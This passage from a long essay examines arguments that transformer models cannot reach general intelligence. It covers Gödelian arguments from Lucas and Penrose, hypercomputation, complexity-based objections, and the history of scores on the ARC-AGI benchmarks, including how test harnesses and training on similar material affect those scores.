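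That comparison is a worst case, in which the chain of thought imitates a Turing machine cell by cell. In a useful chain of thought, a single token can stand for a large amount of work that the layers do in parallel, such as recognising that a chess position is lost or that an equation will factorise. The objection applies to reasoning made up of many tiny steps, each of which needs the previous result. For much of that work, a model can write a program and run it on an ordinary processor at full speed. This solution is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he doubted pure neural networks but thought that one combined with tree search or a separate memory might still reach AGI.

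## Does general intelligence need more than a Turing machine can compute?

With a chain of thought and enough memory, a transformer can carry out any ordinary algorithm, but it still can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. According to premise 3 of the argument against 100-billion-parameter transformers, this limit is decisive because general intelligence requires hypercomputation.

### Why size makes no difference

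A transformer has a finite number of parameters, each stored in a finite number of bits. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. To compute the next token, the chips multiply, add and round numbers in a fixed order. A clerk with a printout of the parameters could do the same sums on paper, though at ten seconds per operation each token would take about 110,000 years. A Turing machine can compute anything a clerk can work out by following fixed rules.

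This reasoning applies to a model with 768 parameters, the smallest that Kaplan and colleagues trained, and to one with 100 trillion. It also applies to chess programs, weather forecasts and any digital simulation of a brain, so premise 3 gives no reason to single out models of GPT-3's size.

*Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2024) argues that any fixed language model, like GPT-3 with its limited context window, is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, a finite automaton that also writes output. The paper only outlines its proofs, and it acknowledges that the equivalent transducer would have an astronomical number of states, so nobody could use it to run or understand a real model.

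Random sampling lets a model answer the same prompt differently each time. Wan and Mei (2025) point out in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that the software uses a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the input includes the seed, the model and its sampler still form a deterministic Turing machine.

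True randomness, for example from radioactive decay, wouldn't help either. In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved that if a machine tossing a fair coin can compute a function with more than a 50 per cent chance of being right, an ordinary Turing machine can compute it too. The Turing machine works through the possible sequences of tosses until those leading to one answer have a combined probability of more than half. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable, but it doesn't hold the answer to any particular question.

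Most tools also don't raise this limit. Calculators, code interpreters and databases are programs, and a single Turing machine can simulate several programs that exchange messages. A web search or a human user is different because it brings in information from outside the system. If people could compute functions that no Turing machine can, a model could get the results by asking them, without being able to compute those functions itself.

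### Can people solve the halting problem?

The standard example of an uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. *Hypercomputation*, Ord's survey of machines that would compute more than a Turing machine can, gives the proof, outlined below, that no program can do this in every case.

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
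2. Use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D halts.
3. Run D on its own text. If D would halt, it runs forever, and if it would run forever, it halts.
4. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Half of the task is easy, because one can run the program and answer "yes" when it stops. The difficulty is with programs that keep running, because no amount of waiting can show that they will never stop.

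People find these cases hard too. A few lines of code can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt on finding one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists, so the program never halts if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians worked on it for more than 250 years without settling it. Anyone with a general ability to solve the halting problem could have settled it by reading the code.

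People do work out whether many particular programs halt, but so can other programs. A problem is uncomputable only if no single method gets *every* case right. For any finite list of programs, a Turing machine with the answers built in gives all the right answers. Everything mathematicians have ever proved is also a finite list, so no record of human achievements could show that people can compute more than a Turing machine can. Anyone who believes they can needs an argument about what people could do in principle.

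### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument of this kind relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any formal system F that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in F". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which is the opposite of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, G(F) cannot be proved in F and is therefore true.

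The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has five steps:

1. A machine works by a finite set of rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
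3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning works against every machine, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument would refute both the theory that the mind is a computer and the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as people. Lucas had Turing machines in mind from the start. Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) admits that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to these machines, but he thought Gödel's theorem offered something more.

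Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms does not answer Lucas's argument, because the new machine has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove either. A rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences doesn't help, because the enlarged system still follows a finite set of rules and has a Gödel sentence of its own. Alan Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered that he didn't need to, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine, and Lucas then has to find only one thing that machine cannot do.

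### The machine can prove the same thing

Step 3 claims too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. Hilary Putnam pointed out in *Minds and Machines* (1960) that the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person would also have to prove that F is consistent, which Putnam thought unlikely if the machine was very complicated.

Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, gives the mathematics behind this reply in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*. He states that the standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove that F is consistent if and only if its Gödel sentence, G(F), is true. Recognising that G(F) is true therefore takes exactly as much knowledge as recognising that F is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

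Examples that use small formal systems can make step 3 look stronger than it is. Most mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they accept the Gödel sentence for those axioms, which the axioms cannot prove. But a machine that starts from the standard axioms of set theory can prove that sentence too, so the example shows only that mathematicians can go beyond a machine limited to the arithmetic axioms. To refute the idea that minds are machines, a mathematician would have to recognize as true the Gödel sentence of a machine that matches her own reasoning, and she may be unable to tell whether that machine is consistent.

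In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers considers what would follow if a sound formal system F, meaning one that proves only truths, captured our reasoning. We could prove that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G(F) is true, but we couldn't prove G(F) or the consistency of F. Chalmers finds nothing paradoxical in this, since F might be as complicated as the brain and nobody can judge the consistency of every system they encounter. Similarly, a person could read all 175 billion of GPT-3's parameters without learning whether the statements it produces are consistent.

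### Are people consistent?

The argument also fails if the reasoning it describes is inconsistent, because Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems. According to Lucas, Putnam suggested to him in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who notice a contradiction give up one of the conflicting claims. In his view, people are fallible rather than inconsistent, and their contradictions resemble a machine's occasional malfunctions.

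This reply assumes that an inconsistent reasoner must derive everything that follows from its contradictions. But a program could hold two incompatible beliefs for years without using them in the same derivation, as people do. Lucas considered a machine that leaves an argument unfinished when it would end in a contradiction, and he dismissed it as arbitrary and irrational. But he was trying to show that people are not machines of any kind, including irrational ones.

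People also can't be sure that their mathematics is free of contradictions. Lucas himself pointed out that intuitive set theory had turned out to be inconsistent, although it was deeply rooted in ordinary thinking. He believed that people could reasonably assert their own consistency, partly because they can resolve to remove any contradiction they find. That resolution is sensible, but it doesn't show that no contradictions remain.

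### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His basic conclusion, more careful than Lucas's, is that human mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm they can *know* to be sound. Chalmers accepts this. A supporter of AI can answer that the algorithm is sound but we cannot see that it is.

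Penrose tried to exclude this possibility. He argued that an algorithm for mathematics would consist of axioms and rules of inference, and that we could see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, because nobody relies on rules that seem fundamentally dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain would instead take in a statement, run a huge calculation and produce a "yes" or "no". One can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program and no easier to check.

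*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better. It doesn't require anyone to inspect F. In his simplified version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose I know that F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound. The system F′, which is F with the true statement "I am F" added, must then be sound too.
3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
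4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I am now reasoning with F and the statement "I am F", so I am equivalent to F′. I can therefore both prove and not prove G(F′), which is a contradiction.
6. F therefore does not capture my reasoning, and the same goes for any other system.

Chalmers replies that step 2 produces a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Suppose a reasoner is certain that her beliefs are consistent, and let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". She works out that if she believed S, she would also believe that she believed it, which contradicts S, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. Since she is certain they are consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe S. But that is S itself, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself.

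This reasoning involves no computer or formal system. Chalmers, who credits the central idea to Daryl McCullough, concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption. The contradiction arises because the reasoner is certain of her own soundness, and people should give up that certainty whether or not their minds are computable.

### What Penrose answered

Penrose (1996) answered nine commentators in the journal *Psyche* and gave this objection the most attention. First, he said his argument needs only the supposition "I am F", not "I know that I am F". If this works, it strengthens the conclusion, because it excludes even an F that we might never identify as our own. Second, he restricted the argument to statements that a particular Turing machine will never halt, which he called P-sentences. The sentence S in Chalmers's reply is about beliefs, so it is not a P-sentence, and a reasoner who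 may assert only P-sentences cannot fall into the contradiction.

To show that such a reasoner is possible, Penrose described one that asserts all the true P-sentences and no false ones. This reasoner can consistently trust itself, but by definition it can also solve the halting problem. The example shows that self-trust isn't always contradictory, but it doesn't show that mathematicians are entitled to the same trust or that they are anything like this reasoner. They have not been able to decide, for example, whether the P-sentence "the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture never halts" is true.

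Some critics emphasised that humans make mistakes. Penrose replied that mathematical errors can be corrected, and that he was concerned with an ideal standard of proof that mathematicians strive towards and can recognise. He added that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But a community of programs could also correct errors by checking each other's proofs, and recognising a proof as valid is computable once the axioms are fixed. Recognising *all* the true P-sentences is uncomputable, but nothing suggests that people can do that, even as an ideal.

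He also thought it far-fetched that we run on an algorithm too complicated for us to recognise as sound. Natural selection would have had to produce that algorithm, even though advanced mathematics made no difference to our remote ancestors. He thought selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he believed is not computational. But a general capacity to learn could have spread for the same reasons, and it could be computable. Advanced mathematics would not have had to be built in, because later generations could have developed and taught it.

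In *Why Gödel's Theorem Cannot Refute Computationalism* (1998), Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford trace the difficulties in the Gödelian argument to ambiguous words. The argument seems convincing only because it shifts between precise and imprecise senses of key terms such as "mathematician". An ideal mathematician who never errs and never runs out of time might compute more than any Turing machine can, but none is known to exist, and no one has proved that real mathematicians reason soundly.

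One can reject Penrose's argument without believing that minds are computers. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view. He corrected several of Penrose's logical errors, and Penrose accepted the corrections, though Feferman thought the errors did not undermine the case by themselves.

Lucas and Penrose would need another step to reach premise 3. Lucas conceded that the question on which the machine fails is "niggling, even trivial", and said he was discussing whether minds and machines are the *same*, not which is superior. AGI needs only to match people on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with a well-educated adult, and most such adults have never followed Gödel's proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is about economically useful work, which does not include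 asserting the Gödel sentence of one's own mind.

### The two Church-Turing theses

In its original form, the Church-Turing thesis does not rule out hypercomputation, although people often answer premise 3 by claiming that it does. The thesis is about effective calculation, in which a person with pen and paper follows fixed instructions that require no insight. It is the claim that a function can be calculated this way if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. A brain may do things that are not effective calculation, so the thesis leaves open what brains can do.

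The *physical* Church-Turing thesis is much stronger. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, states it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can. He argues that, as far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics governs everything in the universe, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If this is right, even a process that threw quantum particles into a black hole and decoded the radiation that came out would compute nothing that a Turing machine could not.

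The physicist Matthew Fox acknowledges that the complete laws of physics are unknown. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that if some of the best minds of the twentieth century failed to design a machine more powerful than a Turing machine, that shows only that the problem is hard. He compared the theory of computation with geometry before mathematicians took non-Euclidean alternatives seriously. Einstein later used a non-Euclidean geometry to describe the universe.

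Premise 3 requires the physical thesis to be false and brains to use a physical process that no Turing machine can compute. Penrose proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and depends on a still unknown theory of quantum gravity. But if neurons can use an uncomputable process, engineers might build a device that uses it too, so premise 3 would rule out transformers without ruling out artificial intelligence in general. Lucas also thought that people might one day construct an artificial mind, though he would not have called it a machine.

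### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Some neural networks can, in theory, compute more than Turing machines can. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied recurrent networks whose weights, the parameters that set the strength of each connection, could be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many digits. These networks compute exactly what Turing machines can if their weights are rational numbers such as 3/8, but arbitrary real weights let them compute functions that no Turing machine can, as Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz explain in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* (2007).

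A simplified example shows where the extra power comes from. Number all possible programs, and let x be a decimal between 0 and 1 whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. If the first program halts, the second runs forever and the next two halt, x begins 0.1011. A network can read off the first digit, d, by computing

d = σ(12x − 0.2)

where σ replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. For x = 0.1011, the value in brackets is 1.0132, so d = 1. The network then computes 10x − d = 0.011, which moves the next digit into first place. This time the value in brackets is −0.068, so d = 0. By repeating these two steps n times, the network finds out whether the nth program halts.

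The network solves the halting problem with a little arithmetic only because the weight already contained every answer. Martin Davis, a pioneer of computability theory, made this objection in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), arguing that the networks produce uncomputable results because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz add his observation that if the weights are irrational but computable, like the square root of 2, the network can do no more than a Turing machine, even though the weights have infinitely many digits.

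Transformers cannot use this method. A weight stored in 16 bits could hold the answers for at most 16 programs, and training is itself a computation on finite data, so it cannot find the uncomputable number. Brains are analogue, so a synapse's strength might vary continuously. But to read the hundredth digit, the brain would have to keep that strength accurate to one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz note that noise limits the precision of analogue hardware and that most experts doubt anyone could build such a network, but they don't rule out that one exists in nature.

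### Does an endless series of models do better?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's conclusion seems to favour language models. Although a single fixed model is a finite-state machine, they claim that a *lineage* of models has "super-Turing" power. A lineage is an endless sequence of models in which each replaces the last and receives its accumulated knowledge. The switch may happen because the old model has run out of memory or the technology has improved.

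Wiedermann and van Leeuwen measure what a lineage can do by comparing it with an interactive Turing machine with advice. An interactive machine receives its input bit by bit, and later inputs can depend on its earlier outputs. Advice is an extra string of symbols from outside, which can depend on how much input the machine has received but not on what that input was. They argue that every lineage can be imitated by such a machine, and every such machine by a lineage. When the machine imitates a lineage, the advice is a full description of the next model.

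In the other direction, each model imitates the Turing machine while the machine's working memory fits inside it. The model treats every possible state of the machine's tape as a word and predicts the next one. For a tape of 100 binary cells, its vocabulary would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ words, or about 10³⁰. When the tape outgrows the model or the machine receives new advice, a larger model replaces it. The proof shows that such models could exist, but they would not be a practical way to build a computer.

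A Turing machine already has an unlimited tape, so growing memory alone would not take the lineage beyond it. The extra power comes from the advice. The definition doesn't require an algorithm to produce the advice, so on paper it could even contain the answer to one case of the halting problem for each length of input. The advice can therefore supply uncomputable information, as the uncomputable weight does in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen explicitly claim only that an interactive machine without advice cannot imitate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems.

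Whether real lineages can compute more than a Turing machine depends on where their updates come from. If an algorithm designs each new model from the previous one and a computable stream of data, a single Turing machine can run the entire process. To do more than a Turing machine, a lineage would need developers, users or an environment to supply something no algorithm could. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen infer that generating knowledge is in general not algorithmic, but their definition of a lineage already allows non-algorithmic updates, and they don't show that any real updates are of this kind.

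The result gives no individual model more computational power, since each model in the lineage is still a finite-state machine. Any series of models that people release will also be finite, so one Turing machine could simulate them all. Still, some versions of premise 3 unfairly compare a person, who learns from the world for decades, with a fixed transformer. If outside information can take a person beyond what a Turing machine can compute, it can do the same for a series of updated models.

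### Is the mind too complex to model?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, without relying on Gödel's theorem. They start from the claim that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system. They say such systems cannot be modelled mathematically in a way that would run on a computer, because their parts and the ways those parts interact change, and past behaviour is not a reliable sample of future behaviour.

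But a system can be unpredictable without being uncomputable. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. A computer can still simulate realistic weather for that day. Similarly, perhaps no model will ever predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday, but AGI requires sensible answers rather than exact predictions, and many different answers can be sensible.

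Their argument also works only if AGI depends on a model of the human mind. Developers of language models train a network on what people have written rather than writing equations for the brain, and the network may solve a problem by a method that no brain uses. But Landgrebe and Smith argued in an earlier paper that human dialogue is too varied and changes too constantly for any machine to master, and the same concern applies to systems that learn from examples. Training works when new situations resemble old ones, and they believe that human life keeps producing situations that don't.

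This is the strongest part of their case, but it concerns how well systems generalise from their training, which researchers can test. People also learn from a limited past and face a changing world. To prove that machines cannot cope with this, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify what enables people to cope and show that no program could have it.

### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

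In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues assume, contrary to premise 3, that human cognition may well be computable, but argue that nobody can get it by training a system on data. They say the problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. For comparison, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for n = 100. A computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take 40,000 years, and adding 1 to n would double the time.

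Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and sample as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. Her task is to find a program of limited size that does only slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might. They prove that if she had an efficient method that always worked, she could also efficiently solve a class of problems that computer scientists widely believe have no efficient solution. They conclude that systems built this way will remain poor imitations of human cognition.

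Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argues that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data (which situations occur and which behaviour goes with them). The theorem concerns a learner that must succeed on every distribution, including ones that hide a hard mathematical puzzle. Imitating people requires success only on the human distribution, and nobody has proved that this one is hard.

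Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove theorems about it. It would also have to account for the inductive biases of a particular learning system, which are its built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns to others. A transformer favours some programs over others, and if its biases suit human language and behaviour, learning to reproduce them may be far easier than in the worst case.

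These arguments need different premises, and they would exclude different things.

| Argument | Premise in dispute | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | People can know that their own mathematical reasoning is sound | Any Turing machine as a complete model of a mind |
| Hypercomputation in the brain | Brains use uncomputable physical processes, and general intelligence depends on them | AGI on any digital computer |
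| Landgrebe and Smith | AGI requires a model of the mind that no computer can run | AGI on any computer |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst cases | Learning human-like cognition from data with realistic resources |

Only the argument from intractability depends on the amount of computation, so it is the most relevant to the scaling hypothesis. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst cases, each modest improvement could require a huge increase in compute, and resources would run out long before models reached AGI. Progress would slow sharply while models continued to grow, which does not follow from the other three arguments.

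## How have larger systems done on tests that scale was said not to solve?

The clearest record comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet criticizes the industry's reliance on language models, and *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, because with enough training data a system can become skilled at almost any fixed task without being intelligent. He made every puzzle different and gave only a few examples of each, so that a model could not succeed just by training on more data. The test is now in its third version, and models have reached high scores on all three.

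### Coloured grids

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of grids, at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. People take about 30 seconds per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of the test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

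GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020. In the same year, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won a public competition with about 20 per cent. Four years and several larger models later, GPT-4o had reached only 5 per cent, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) recounts. (ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests.)

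The scores jumped in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 unpublished tasks. The model scored 75.7 per cent with 6 samples, or about 335,000 tokens, per task, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples, or about 57 million tokens, per task. The 172-fold increase in inference compute roughly halved the error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, it also raised the cost per task from $26 to $4,560, while a person would do a task for about $5.

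Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but denied that it vindicated scaling as developers had practised it from 2019 to 2023. He thought no amount of extra compute would have taken GPT-4 to the same score. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize later reported that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested. Doubts about that run matter less now, because ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

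### "Scale is not enough"

ARC Prize released the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and advertised it with the words "Scale is not enough". It has the same kind of grids but harder rules. A task might require several rules in succession, or a symbol in the grid might determine which rule applies. People need about five minutes per task on average. More than 400 untrained volunteers tried the tasks, and at least two solved each one.

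When ARC-AGI-2 launched, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.3 per cent, eWeek reported. Scores were still around 3 per cent in May 2025. By December, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per task, and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers had scored 54 per cent. By July 2026 the best score was above 90 per cent.

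Before the launch, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent on the new version, even with a lot of compute, while a smart person would score over 95. The new tasks did expose a weakness in the models of the time, as he expected, but it lasted only about sixteen months.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and how to win by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

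The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level, so 100 per cent is not a typical individual's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

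The score rewards players for learning quickly. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a typical number for the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total, so completing the first level of every game at human speed, and nothing else, would earn 6.7 per cent.

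The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, so most models were failing even the introductory levels or wasting many moves on them. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 per cent, and the website Noqta reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. The table shows how much sooner high scores came with each version.

| Test | Date | System | Score (%) |
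|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 |
| | December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7 |
| | December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5 |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | March 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| | July 2026 | Best system | Above 90 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
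| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7 |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |

The scoring formula makes some of these jumps look larger than the change in the models. Because it squares efficiency, a model that finishes the same levels in a third of the moves gets nine times the score. Even so, a model has to complete nearly every level of nearly every game to reach 99.9 per cent.

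### One model, two scores

Astra's last two scores differ because ARC Prize used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test, for each. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long.

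OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated a sixth as many tokens.

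For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning effort in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, it did better with no reasoning (35.2 per cent) than with a little (17.5 per cent), possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

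The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8, which many reports compared, came from different harnesses. The fair comparison between the models is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a large gain. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9, is better for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That description doesn't fit the Provider Adapter well, because the features ARC Prize describes manage memory and contain no advice about the games.

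With this harness, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. However, the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

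ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the foundation considers them far simpler than the open-ended real world. It also believes that an AGI should solve them with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short with that harness. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether an AI can improve itself.

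### Did the models learn the test?

A model can still score well on secret tasks because it has practised on very similar ones. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but did not mention ARC-AGI or explain that the numbers stood for colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training.

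A developer can also train a model on far more than the published tasks. A model can generate similar puzzles and attempt them, a program can check its answers, and the developer can train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of practice puzzles. The secret tasks in the first two versions resembled the public ones, so little in them would be new to a model with this much practice. It would be skilled at grid puzzles, but Chollet designed the test to measure how quickly a system learns, not how much it has practised.

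Narrow systems have also done fairly well. The team that won the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters, using artificial practice tasks and further training on each test task before answering it. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.3 per cent on the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. Neither system can write an essay or hold a conversation, so a moderate score is weak evidence of general ability. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly asked whether o3's score showed intelligence or the limits of the test.

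The third version is better protected. ARC Prize deliberately made its 110 private games different from the 25 public ones, and it ignores public scores in its official ranking because people can build their own knowledge of the games into a harness. It demonstrated this in April 2026 with a harness containing as much human help as possible, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, when unaided models were below 1 per cent on the private ones. Such help often fails to transfer to other games. With one specialised harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another.

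None of these precautions can rule out that a developer trained its model on thousands of home-made games of the same general type. But Astra's play suggests that it works out the rules for itself. Its notes record objects, controls and plans in a compact notation that it made up. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Practice on similar games could have taught it to work this way, but it would still have had to discover the rules of each new game.

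In October 2026, the company Artificial Analysis added many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks to its widely used index of model ability. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reported that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. Training aimed at the old tasks could explain the fall, but so could a weakness with ambiguous questions, because the index introduced secrecy and ambiguity at the same time.

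A system that fails an ARC-AGI test cannot do puzzles most people find easy, so it is not an AGI by any definition that requires matching people. Passing removes that objection, but the system may still lack abilities the test did not cover. Chollet's 2024 criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single score can meet that criterion, but each new version makes such tasks harder to find.

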